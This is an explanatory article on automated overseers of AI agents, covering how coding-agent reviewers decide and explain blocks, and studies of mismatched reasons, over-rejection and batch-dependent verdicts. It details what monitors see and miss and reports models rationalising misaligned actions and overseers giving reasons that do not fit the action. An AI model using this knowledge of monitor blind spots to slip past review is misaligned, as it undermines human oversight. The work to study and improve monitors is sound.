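# Whether an AI overseer's stated reason matches the action it judged

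## What does an automated overseer decide, and what should its reason match?

An automated overseer is a language model that reviews the actions or outputs of an AI system or a person and returns a verdict. Companies use overseers to approve or block what software agents do and to grade other models' answers. An overseer that watches an agent's actions is a monitor, and one that grades or compares outputs is a judge. The *item* is the single action, answer or transcript being judged. The *verdict* is the overseer's decision on the item, which can be an approval or a block, a score, or a preference between two answers. Most overseers can also write a sentence or two to justify the verdict, which is the *stated reason*, or what the research literature calls a rationale.

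A user may read the reason to decide whether to overrule a block. An agent may use it to guide its next attempt, and an auditor (a person, program or second model that checks the overseer's reasons) may use it to judge whether the overseer works. All three uses assume that the reason matches the verdict and the item that accompany it. That assumption can fail in several ways, with different causes.

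### Three reviewers of coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task through tool calls, such as reading files, running shell commands and fetching web pages. Some of these calls can do damage, so the programs that run agents have usually asked the user for permission first. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and the code editor company Cursor have each built a second model that can review actions in the user's place.

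Anthropic's version is auto mode. Reads and ordinary edits inside the project folder skip review, and most other actions go to a model that Anthropic calls the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than read-only lookups, and the project's file of standing instructions. It does not receive the results of tool calls, with a few exceptions. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether the project has any and passes the answer to the classifier.

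Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the two-stage classifier used at launch. The first stage answered only yes or no, with instructions to lean toward blocking. If it flagged an action, the second stage took the same input and reasoned in writing before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the benign actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The full pipeline let through 17% of a small sample of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In a later test, Anthropic planted dangerous commands among the prompts shown to 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%.

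When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the denial with a reason and looks for another way to do the task. Since version 2.1.208, which Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.208* (2026) dates to July 13, the reason in most sessions has been the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", because the classifier scores each action on a severity scale and writes no explanation. Some sessions run a model that writes a short explanation, which Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* advises users to treat as a hint about which destination or intent the classifier was missing. The notice on the user's screen shows the tool and the reason but not the command, so a user who wants to check the reason against the command has to find the call in the conversation.

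OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to files and the network. Auto-review decides whether to approve requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how often this happens with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and Auto-review judged the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The approval rate was 99.1% for requests to leave the sandbox and 99.93% for all actions. The figures are from spring 2026, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review that summer.

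The Codex reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it gets the exact request and a compact transcript, which typically holds the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. It returns a decision and a rationale. After a denial, Codex passes the rationale to the main agent and instructs it to take a materially safer path or stop and ask. The user can approve a recently denied action for a single retry, which the reviewer also judges.

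Cursor's product is also called Auto-review. It runs calls on the user's allowlist at once and sandboxes what it can. The rest go to a small classifier model, along with the user's current request and any custom instructions (Cursor, *Auto-review Run Mode*). The classifier can open files before it decides, because whether a command that runs a script is safe may depend on what the script contains. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. The agent receives the explanation for a block. If it still judges that the action makes sense, Cursor shows the user an approval prompt (Cursor, *Run Modes*).

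The three products' percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the products. Anthropic's 0.4% is the share of harmless actions blocked by mistake. OpenAI's figures imply that 0.9% of requests to leave a sandbox are denied, and Cursor's 4% covers what remains after an allowlist and a sandbox. In all three products, the agent is usually the first to read the overseer's reason and acts on it immediately.

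### How a model writes a verdict and a reason

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It takes in the sequence of tokens supplied to it, called its context, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the end of the context, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This randomness is one reason an overseer can return different verdicts on identical input. Gomes and McPeak ran the same cases repeatedly to look for such flips and found that they usually indicated an underspecified policy or prompt.

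An overseer's context usually has three parts: the instructions, the history of the task so far, and the item to be judged. An early-2026 change to the Codex source code, *Add guardian follow-up reminder*, shows one layout. The program puts marker lines before and after the transcript of the history, does the same for the request for approval, and ends with the format for the answer. These markers are just more tokens to the model. They make it more likely to treat the history as background and the request as the thing to judge, but they do not isolate the parts from each other. A customer file mentioned forty lines earlier can affect the next token, just as the command under review can.

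*Context contamination* occurs when material about other items, or earlier verdicts, changes how the overseer judges or describes the present item. In March 2026, OpenAI's engineers cleared the reviewer's history before each review so that earlier decisions would not "leak into later approvals", according to *Charley Cunningham*, Navigara's record of one engineer's code changes. The most thorough remedy is a *fresh context*, a new model call that contains only the instructions and the item to be judged. But the overseer may need the history to understand the item. *codex-rs* records that in April 2026 Owen Lin fixed a fault in the Codex reviewer that replaced the whole transcript with a placeholder when a conversation grew too long. The fault could remove the recent tool call that explained what the reviewer was judging, especially when the request was for network access.

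The order of the answer matters as well, because each token the model writes becomes part of the context for the tokens after it. If the format puts the verdict first, the model writes the reason with the verdict already on the page, and the text of the reason cannot have influenced the verdict. If the reasoning comes first, it can influence the verdict, though nothing guarantees that it does. The launch version of auto mode had its second stage reason first. The answer format in *Add guardian follow-up reminder* has the opposite order: a risk level and a risk score, then the rationale, then a list of the messages that served as evidence. (A model that reasons in hidden text before its final answer may have settled the matter earlier still.)

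### A worked example

The following case is invented. A user asks a coding agent to tidy up a project and make sure that it still works. The agent proposes three actions, one after another:

1. delete the build folder, which the next build will recreate;
2. post a file of customer addresses at a public link;
3. run the unit tests.

The company's policy allows routine work inside the project and forbids sending customer data outside the company unless the user asks for it. The tests use made-up data and send nothing. By that policy, the overseer should approve the deletion, block the upload and approve the tests. It gets the first two right but blocks the tests "because this would expose customer data".

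*Reason-item match* means that the stated reason describes the item under review and not another one. There is no match here because the reason describes the upload and nothing about the tests.

*Reason-verdict agreement* means that the stated reason, if true, supports the verdict. It holds here because blocking the tests would be correct if running them exposed customer data. Someone who saw only the verdict and the reason would notice nothing odd.

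*Right reason* means that the stated reason names the features that decide the case under an independent standard, such as a written policy or expert judgment. It fails here because the tests have no feature that calls for a block. In real cases, more than one feature can be decisive, and an overseer may identify only some of them. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its classifier had let through, it found that in most of them the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a command overwriting a project's shared history, but had misjudged whether something the user said earlier amounted to consent.

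*Faithfulness* means that the stated reason reports what actually led the model to its verdict. In the example, nobody can tell from the stated reason alone whether it is faithful. Perhaps the customer file, still in the context, made a block more likely. The reason would then be faithful in citing the file, but it would connect the file to the wrong action. Or perhaps the overseer blocked the tests because it had just blocked something else, then produced a reason to fit. The log would look the same in both cases, and only an experiment that changes the context and checks the effect on the verdict could distinguish them.

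So two of the relations fail in the original case, and it is unclear whether a third holds. The variations below all concern the upload of the address file, and each is meant to break only one relation.

| Verdict and stated reason | What happened in the model (stipulated) | Relation that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Block: "this would publish customers' invoices at a public link" | It confused the address file with an invoice file from an earlier upload | Reason-item match |
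| Approve: "this would publish customer addresses at a public link" | It weighed the right facts and then wrote the wrong verdict | Reason-verdict agreement |
| Block: "the file is large and would slow down the network" | The size of the file, which is indeed large, led to the block | Right reason |
| Block: "this would publish customer addresses at a public link" | It would have blocked any upload, whatever the file held | Faithfulness |

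A stated reason rarely fails on match alone. If it describes a different action, it usually names features that the judged action lacks, so it cannot be the right reason either. The invoice case is an exception only because both files hold customer data and both would go to a public link. On a strict reading, even that case fails on right reason, because the address file contains no invoices.

A strict reader could also call the reason for the approval in the second row unfaithful, because it omits part of what led to the verdict if it leaves out a slip between the facts and the verdict. An overseer could easily make such a slip when the answer format is confusing. In the first stage of auto mode at launch, for example, "yes" meant block.

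Whether an overseer's stated reason is the right one is a separate question from whether it is faithful. The overseer that blocks the upload over file size reaches the correct verdict and reports its reason accurately, but it would let a small file of customer addresses through. The overseer in the last row gives the reason found in the policy. To show that this reason did not produce its verdict, an auditor would have to replace the address file with something harmless, such as a press release the company has already published, and see whether the block remains.

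## Can an overseer tell which action the evidence describes?

In the worked example, the overseer blocked the unit tests but gave a reason that described the upload. None of the studies reported here measures how often this happens. Doing so would require a log of verdicts and reasons, and someone to decide which action each reason describes. The available evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns how overseers behave when the link between evidence and action is missing or hard to follow.

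### Evidence without a label

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed that link in *Beyond Accuracy*. They built 19 tasks from Yelp reviews in which an assistant recommends a restaurant that has to meet several criteria, and a language model acting as overseer accepts or rejects the recommendation. In one task, the user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville for a small budget, with good food and service. The overseer sees four candidates with their price tiers, seven review excerpts and the recommendation. In the correct version, the assistant recommends Le Sel, which meets all the criteria. In the flawed version, it recommends Chateau West, which is too expensive, and one excerpt complains about an $80 meal for two.

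Every excerpt had a tag giving its topic and whether it was positive or negative. In half of the trials, the tag also named the restaurant, and this was the only difference between trials of the same recommendation. Without the name, nobody could have matched any of the seven excerpts to one of the four candidate restaurants.

Chen and colleagues also varied the trace, a written account of the steps the assistant had supposedly taken. Some trials had no trace, some had a four-step summary, and others had a walkthrough with a claim that the assistant had checked every criterion. The most elaborate version added a claim that the assistant had re-examined the criterion that the flawed recommendation violates. All the traces came from a template, so they were not evidence that any checking had taken place.

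Five models judged each version three times, for a total of 4,551 usable judgments. They rejected more than 99% of the flawed recommendations. These errors were easy to find even without labels. In the Nashville task, for example, the price tier revealed the answer.

Labels made the models much less likely to reject correct recommendations. With the most elaborate trace, adding labels cut the share of correct recommendations that Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b rejected from 96% to 65%. The share fell from 75% to 54% for MiniMax's minimax-m2.5 and from 58% to 30% for Google's gemma-3-27b. Two Claude Opus models made fewer of these mistakes even without labels, and labels reduced them further. Across all models and traces, adding the label multiplied the odds of a wrong rejection by 0.34.

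The overseers had to state a reason, and two other language models sorted the reasons for all 934 wrong rejections. Two people sorted 103 of them independently and largely agreed. About 60% of the reasons given without labels were that the overseer could not tell which restaurant an excerpt described, compared with none of the reasons given with labels.

The overseers were right that the information was missing, but supplying it did not prevent all the wrong rejections they had blamed on its absence. By one sorter's figures, they cited missing labels in about 355 of the 592 wrong rejections. When labels were added, that reason disappeared, but the number of wrong rejections fell by only 250, to 342. The overseers also rejected more actions on the ground that no review positively confirmed some criterion, with the count rising from about 65 to about 164. Some of the rejections first blamed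 on missing labels seem to have remained, with a different stated reason.

Attributing a complaint about one restaurant to another without noticing is more dangerous than admitting that it is unclear which restaurant a review describes. The four categories that Chen and colleagues used (missing link, lack of confirmation, substantive objection, other) don't isolate this error, which would probably be counted as a substantive objection. The finding that 98% of the correct rejections named the violated criterion doesn't rule it out either, because an overseer could correctly name the budget while thinking of the wrong restaurant's bill.

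### Sensitivity and decision criterion

A rise in wrong rejections can mean that an overseer has become worse at telling good work from bad, or only that it has become stricter. Signal detection theory distinguishes these cases with two measures. *Sensitivity* (d′) measures how well the overseer tells flawed items from correct ones. The *decision criterion* (c) measures how readily it rejects items in general.

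Both come from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of flawed items that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct items that it rejects. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.841) = 1 and z(0.159) = −1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means a leaning toward rejection. Suppose that two overseers each judge 1,000 flawed and 1,000 correct items:

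| | Flawed items rejected | Correct items rejected | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 841 | 159 | 2 | 0 | 84% |
| Overseer B | 977 | 500 | 2 | −1 | 74% |

Overseer B separates flawed from correct items as well as A does, but it is less accurate because it rejects items on less evidence of a problem. Raising its threshold for rejection would fix this, whereas using a better model might not.

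Chen and colleagues found this pattern when they made the trace more elaborate. Without labels, adding the detailed walkthrough raised the false-alarm rate from 39% to 60% and lowered accuracy from 80% to 70%. The criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.59, while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66. The effect persisted when the excerpts had labels, with qwen3-next-80b wrongly rejecting 25% of correct recommendations without a trace and 65% with the most elaborate one. The trace had little effect on the two Claude models.

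The claim that sensitivity held steady is weaker than the claim that false alarms rose. The formula for sensitivity (d′) gives an infinite value when the hit rate is 100%, so Chen and colleagues applied a standard correction, and the result depends heavily on that correction when hit rates are close to 100%. Harder errors might have revealed a loss of sensitivity. The tasks also come from a single domain, restaurant recommendation, which is very different from running shell commands. However, agent logs can have a gap similar to the missing label. If a summary keeps the output of a tool call but omits the call, the overseer has evidence about an unknown action.

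### One action at a time or several

An overseer that reviews several planned actions in one call must track which evidence applies to which action. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) measured how the number of actions affects the verdict. They took correct plans from two test environments, a retail customer service desk and AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps through code. They then made faulty versions by replacing one action in each with a wrong one that the software would still accept, such as cancelling another customer's order or changing an address not mentioned in the task.

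Six models judged the faulty and the faultless version in separate calls. The critical action appeared either alone or as the last of two, three, five or eight consecutive steps in one plan. The instructions required every rejection to name a specific fault at a specific step, and forbade rejecting an action merely because earlier steps had not run yet.

An overseer can catch every error by rejecting everything. To account for this, Han and colleagues took the share of faulty stretches that a model rejected and subtracted the share of faultless stretches that it rejected. The difference, called informedness, is 1 for an overseer that rejects every faulty stretch and no faultless ones, and 0 for an overseer that guesses or rejects everything. The table gives informedness for one, two and eight actions.

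| Model | Retail: 1 | Retail: 2 | Retail: 8 | AppWorld: 1 | AppWorld: 2 | AppWorld: 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.78 | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
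| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

All six models did best with one or two actions in both environments. With eight retail actions, five of them rejected every faultless stretch, and the sixth, Llama, rejected 29 of 31.

Much of the decline comes from missing information. When an overseer reviews eight actions before any of them has run, it can't see what the earlier ones would return. When Han and colleagues gave Llama those results for the retail plans, its false rejection rate at eight actions fell from 94% to 29%, and its informedness rose from 0.04 to 0.49. Filler text of similar length had no such effect. In AppWorld, where many calls return nothing, adding the results removed only 38% of the rise in false rejections. So the experiment mostly shows the effect of missing evidence, and only to a lesser extent the effect of confusing several actions.

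The near-total rejection rate is also higher than it would be in a live system. Llama wrongly rejected 28% of correct eight-action stretches that another model had drafted.

The results by error position come closer to showing an overseer mistaking one action for another. In retail stretches of eight actions, Qwen2.5-14B caught every error in the last position but only 24% of errors in the fourth. It also rejected every faultless stretch of that length, so it probably did not simply approve the stretches whose errors it missed. It may have accepted the faulty action and blamed a later one. Each rejection identifies a step, so comparing that step with the one where the researchers planted the error could settle this and supply the count missing from this literature.

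Some of the reasons described faults that did not exist. Llama rejected a single exchange of goods in which the requested and proposed items were identical, on the ground that "size and other specs do not match for some items". It also rejected another correct exchange twice. When the exchange was the last of two actions, Llama's reason was that it involved an item the customer had not asked for. When it was the last of five, the reason was that it concerned an order the overseer had not yet seen. In nine of the 31 faultless retail cases, the reason changed in this way, from an alleged mismatch in a short sequence of actions to missing evidence in a longer one. These figures rest on reason codes that the model chose itself, and nobody systematically checked the codes against the written explanations.

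These results support judging one request or call at a time, as the coding products described earlier do, though the case for exactly one is less clear. Llama wrongly rejected 42% of single retail actions and 19% of pairs, and Han and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra step of context. But adding meaningless filler to single actions lowered the error rate to 23%, so the context may not be the explanation.

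### Explaining an action presented as deliberate

A stated reason can describe the right action and cite the right figures without giving grounds to accept the action. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) studies a program that adjusts power generation to follow German electricity demand. At each step, a language model receives the program's estimate of demand, the latest reading, a forecast and the action taken. It then writes one sentence explaining the action to a human operator.

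Raval and colleagues selected 20 misaligned actions for each of three models. They called an action misaligned if it went against the next change in demand and the program's own planner had ranked an action in the other direction higher. The prompt presented each action as the program's deliberate choice. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20 actions, and Gemini justified 19. In their explanations, the models cited correct figures to present the actions as saving costs, smoothing demand or following the forecast.

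The prompt asked why the program had chosen the action and told the model to focus on practical implications, "not the math", so a model that supplied a justification was following its instructions. The 80% to 95% figure therefore doesn't measure how often an overseer would approve bad actions. Raval and colleagues did not test a neutral question, such as whether the action fitted the data. They also did not record how they had picked the 20 cases, and they wrote down the formal definition of misalignment only after the experiment. The explainer lacked some of the information that showed the actions were wrong, because it saw a forecast instead of the actual next demand and never saw the planner's ranking. All three models are now old.

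The cases do show that checking a reason's facts against the item is not enough. An auditor who compared each megawatt figure with the record would have found nothing wrong.

The record can also be false. In another test, Raval and colleagues added 600 megawatts to each of ten successive demand readings, which moved the program's estimate by up to 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations from this period included any doubt about the readings. But the shift was less than 1% of the grid's capacity, and the researchers did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have detected it.

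### Testing a diagnosis by replay

Another way to check an overseer's diagnosis is to act on it and see whether the outcome improves. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this in a simulated back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders, write to customers and correct stock records. Before each irreversible action in a recorded run, a supervising model sees the run so far and the pending action, and either lets the action proceed or intervenes. It can intervene only once per run, and when it does, it explains why in a sentence or two and supplies a replacement action.

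The test then restores the simulation to its exact state before the pending action, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue on its own five times. As a control, it does the same with the agent's original action, because an agent sometimes recovers on a second try without help. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original, in percentage points. The supervisor can't pass instructions to the agent, because the software discards or shortens free text in the replacement.

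Canale and Soulis also asked models to diagnose recorded runs. The models could see the whole run and knew that it had failed. In one run, a customer was owed compensation for late deliveries, and the agent failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Grok 4.7 replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five with its original email, so the diagnosis scored +80. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund amount one step earlier. The agent then failed all five times, compared with three successes in five with its original refund, so the diagnosis scored −60.

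Five models supervised 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. Four of the models also diagnosed the 62 failures afterward.

| Supervisor | Live score on failing runs | Interventions on succeeding runs | Score after the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +47.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +32.3 |
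| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +37.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +45.2 |

The interventions raised the success rate of failing runs by 31 to 46 points, and the few unnecessary ones did no measurable harm on average. GPT-6.1 Sol was 14.5 points better at diagnosing a failure afterwards than at preventing it. The other three models showed no clear difference between the two.

A high score confirms that the replacement made success more likely at that point in the run, which reading the diagnosis could not confirm. But it doesn't test the written explanation, because the scoring never uses it. A supervisor could stop the right refund and supply the right amount, but write an explanation about a different customer's order, and still get the same score.

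A successful repair also does not show where the failure began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund can repair the failure, so two supervisors could name different steps and both score well. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time.

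A correct explanation can also earn a low score. GPT-6.1 Sol made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, in 81% of its live interventions on failing runs, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. It also tended to step in early. Its explanation may have been right about what the agent had overlooked, but the agent still had to make the later decision itself and could repeat the mistake.

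## Do other items in the same prompt change a verdict?

An overseer's instructions are often much longer than the item it judges, and a user who sends each item separately pays for those instructions every time. Many practitioners therefore put a batch of items in one prompt and ask for a list of verdicts. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of classifying 100,000 texts on four variables. Putting 25 texts and all four variables in each call, instead of one text and one variable, reduces the number of calls from 400,000 to 4,000 and the token cost by more than 80%. A review of digital health trials, *Retrieval-to-abstraction LLM-assisted literature synthesis*, screened article titles 25 at a time for similar reasons.

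Batching assumes that an item's verdict doesn't depend on the other items in the prompt or its position in the list. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested this assumption. In one example, a human grader had marked a student's answer to a science question correct. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, also graded the answer correct when it was alone in the prompt, with a probability of 0.97. In two random batches of 25 answers, the model graded it partially correct, with probabilities of 1.00 and 0.85. In a third batch, the model graded it correct again, with a probability of 1.00. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction did not change the verdict.

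### How one verdict can depend on another item

Suppose that a prompt contains three items, and let x stand for all three texts together. The model writes the verdicts y₁, y₂ and y₃ in that order, so the probability of the whole answer is

P(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

where the bar means "given". The last factor shows what can affect the third verdict. It depends on x, which includes the texts of the first two items, and on the two verdicts that the model has already written. Xie and Alanwar call these two routes the text channel and the verdict channel. For the third verdict to be independent of the other items, the last factor would have to equal P(y₃ | x₃), where x₃ is the third text alone. A model might behave that way, but nothing in its design forces it to.

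Both channels are forms of context contamination. If the overseer in the worked example had received the deletion, the upload and the unit tests in one prompt, the mention of customer addresses (the text channel) or its earlier decision to block the upload (the verdict channel) could have affected its verdict on the tests.

An item's context in a batch consists of its position in the prompt (its slot), which other items share the prompt (its membership), and the order of those other items. An overseer is *separable* if it gives each item the same verdict in every context. The flip rate between two random batchings measures how far an overseer is from being separable.

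Let p be the probability that the overseer flags a given item in a random batch. Two independent random batches produce conflicting decisions on that item with probability 2p(1 − p), since either batch could be the one in which the overseer flags it. An item that the overseer flags in 80% of batches therefore gets conflicting decisions in 32% of pairs. The probability of conflict is 50% for p = 0.5, and zero only if p is 0 or 1. The expected flip rate is the average of 2p(1 − p) over all items.

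### What a new batch changes

Xie and Alanwar used three tasks with 2,000 items each. In the first, models rated the harm in social media comments on a five-level scale, and a rating of level 2 or above counted as flagging the comment. In the second, they graded short science answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct, and the decision was whether the answer was correct. In the third, they predicted star ratings from the text of Yelp reviews, and the decision was whether the rating was at least four stars.

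Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged every item alone and in batches of 25, with the items randomly divided into batches three times. The models always chose the most probable token, so no verdict changed because of random sampling. Because any change to a prompt can tip a few borderline verdicts, Xie and Alanwar also measured the effect of trivial changes: renaming the items' labels, rewording the instruction, and running the same prompts one at a time on the hardware. The table compares the percentage of decisions that changed in a new random batch with the largest effect of any trivial change.

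| Model | Harm: new batch | Harm: trivial change | Grading: new batch | Grading: trivial change | Stars: new batch | Stars: trivial change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 4.6 | 12.9 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-4 | 13.0 | 4.4 | 10.7 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Granite | 15.7 | 5.9 | 21.7 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| GLM-4 | 16.2 | 6.5 | 15.6 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

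Moving items to a new batch changed 11% to 22% of decisions on harm and grading, about one in seven on average. Across six batches, 25% to 50% of the items received at least one decision that conflicted with the others, so the changes were not confined to a small group of items. Smaller batches helped only a little. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from the decision made when the same item was judged alone, compared with 12% to 23% with fifty items per prompt.

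Star ratings were much more stable, probably because the task is easy. A new batch changed the written rating of 16% to 21% of reviews, but mostly between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the threshold, such as from four stars to five. Xie and Alanwar limit their claim to ambiguous tasks because the star ratings did not meet the standard they had set before the experiment for calling the effect general. Items that a model was sure about when it saw them alone were less likely to flip, but on harm and grading they still did so in 6% to 21% of cases.

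Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions on harm and grading, which was 4.2 to 9.1 percentage points more than trivial changes caused. Qwen3-32B changed 14.6% of its harm decisions, almost as many as Qwen3-8B, so size alone does not explain the difference. None of these models is close to the frontier, and proprietary models may be more or less sensitive. Xie and Alanwar report an earlier study of a closed moderation model that judged Chinese comments in batches of 16, but they have not released its data. Batching changed 9.2% and 10.7% of the model's decisions on two test sets, while repeating identical batches changed 1.7% and 1.5%.

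### How accuracy can hold steady

Pipal and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about batching. They gave eight commercial models 3,962 tweets that experts had already classified, in batches of up to 1,000. Six models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy with batches of up to 100. The other two, both small OpenAI reasoning models, lost 27 to 36 points at the largest batch sizes. The researchers call batches of 25 to 100 safe for most current models and note that the added error is smaller than the disagreement between the human coders.

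The flip rate can be high even when accuracy stays the same, because accuracy counts errors without recording which items they fall on. Suppose an overseer judges the same 1,000 items in two different batchings and makes 250 errors each time, 180 of them on the same items. Each batching then has 70 errors that the other doesn't, so 140 verdicts differ, although accuracy is 75% in both. In general, the flip rate is the sum of the two error rates minus twice the rate of shared errors.

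Xie and Alanwar found the same pattern. They measured quality with AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive item (such as one that people judged harmful) higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Batching changed AUROC on harm and grading by between −0.033 and +0.010. Qwen3-4B's AUROC on harm was 0.781 for single comments and 0.777 in batches. Few validation tests would flag that difference, even though a new batch changed 13.3% of the model's decisions.

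With a cutoff, a small context effect can also flip many decisions while barely lowering AUROC. Xie and Alanwar model each decision as a hidden score that either exceeds a threshold or doesn't. If the threshold is at the median, a context effect that accounts for 1% of the variance in scores flips 4.5% of decisions, and one that accounts for 10% flips 14.4%. The share of decisions flipped grows with the square root of the variance that the context adds, while the loss of AUROC grows roughly in proportion to that variance.

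In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had models decide which papers to include in five literature reviews. Screening papers in batches instead of one at a time changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions, depending on the review, and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's. For one review, batches of 20 raised Llama's F2 score, which penalizes missing a relevant paper more heavily than including an irrelevant one, from 0.37 to 0.46, even though batching corrected 29 decisions and made 85 correct ones wrong.

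Some of GPT-5-mini's changes may be due to chance. Pipal and colleagues note that users can't turn off random sampling for this model, and Hida and colleagues did not repeat identical calls to measure its effect. In an earlier study, *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) had the same model screen 790 references for a medical review. By contrast, the share of relevant papers it found there stayed stable up to batches of about 150 to 200, according to Hida and colleagues.

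Scores that rank search results can hide changes in the same way. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) compared five trained models that score search results in a shared prompt. The models' ranking quality was nearly identical. But when the researchers shuffled the search results and kept those that scored above a cutoff, the sets kept under different orders overlapped by 66% for the least stable model and 84% for the most stable.

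A researcher estimating what share of tweets concern a topic can tolerate flipped verdicts that cancel out, but those flips still matter to a person whose comment a platform removes because of one. Batching can also change the totals. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments when it judged them alone and 31% in batches, while its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835.

The reassuring result also comes from short English tweets on a single subject, and batching may do more harm with harder material. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested judges that check an agent's work against several criteria. When they checked five criteria for a coding task in one call instead of one criterion per call, the overall score of GLM-5.1 fell by 35.4 points and that of DeepSeek V4 Flash by 31.6. For research reports, no drop exceeded 6.5 points. Each batch combined criteria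 for the same piece of work, so the study did not test the effect of mixing unrelated items.

### Order, position and neighbours

Shuffling a batch changes an item's slot and the order of its neighbours, but not which items are in the batch (its membership). Xie and Alanwar found that shuffling alone changed 10% to 21% of decisions on harm and grading. By comparing several such conditions, they estimated how much each factor contributed to the variation in hidden scores between random batches. The order of the neighbours accounted for 42% to 69%, the slot for 9% to 32%, and membership for 1% to 25%. A later run, in which the models judged each batch in nine different orders, gave a more precise estimate of 11% to 22% for membership. The rest of the variation comes from combinations of slot and membership.

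Xie and Alanwar separated the effect of the neighbouring items' texts from the effect of the model's earlier verdicts. They stopped the model just before it wrote its verdict on a chosen item, edited the prompt or the answer so far, and then read the probabilities for the next verdict. Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions on harm and grading. Replacing only the neighbouring items' texts changed 9% to 26%. Replacing both changed 9% to 22%, less than the two separate effects added together.

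The content of the earlier verdicts also mattered. Lowering each of them by one level changed 8% to 54% of decisions. When the researchers instead replaced them with the verdicts the model gave when it judged each neighbour alone, only 2% to 12% of decisions changed.

Part of the measured effect may be an artefact of the editing, because a swap leaves the model with texts and verdicts that don't belong together, and such mismatches made it less certain. But a comparison without any edits also suggests that earlier verdicts influence later ones. When an item's neighbours changed order, 4.0% of decisions flipped if the item was in the first slot, where the model had not yet written any verdicts, compared with 9.9% to 11.8% in the other slots tested.

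The models in these experiments wrote a single digit for each item and no explanation. The results therefore show that other items in the prompt can affect a verdict, but not whether a model would also describe another item's text in its stated reason, as the overseer in the worked example did.

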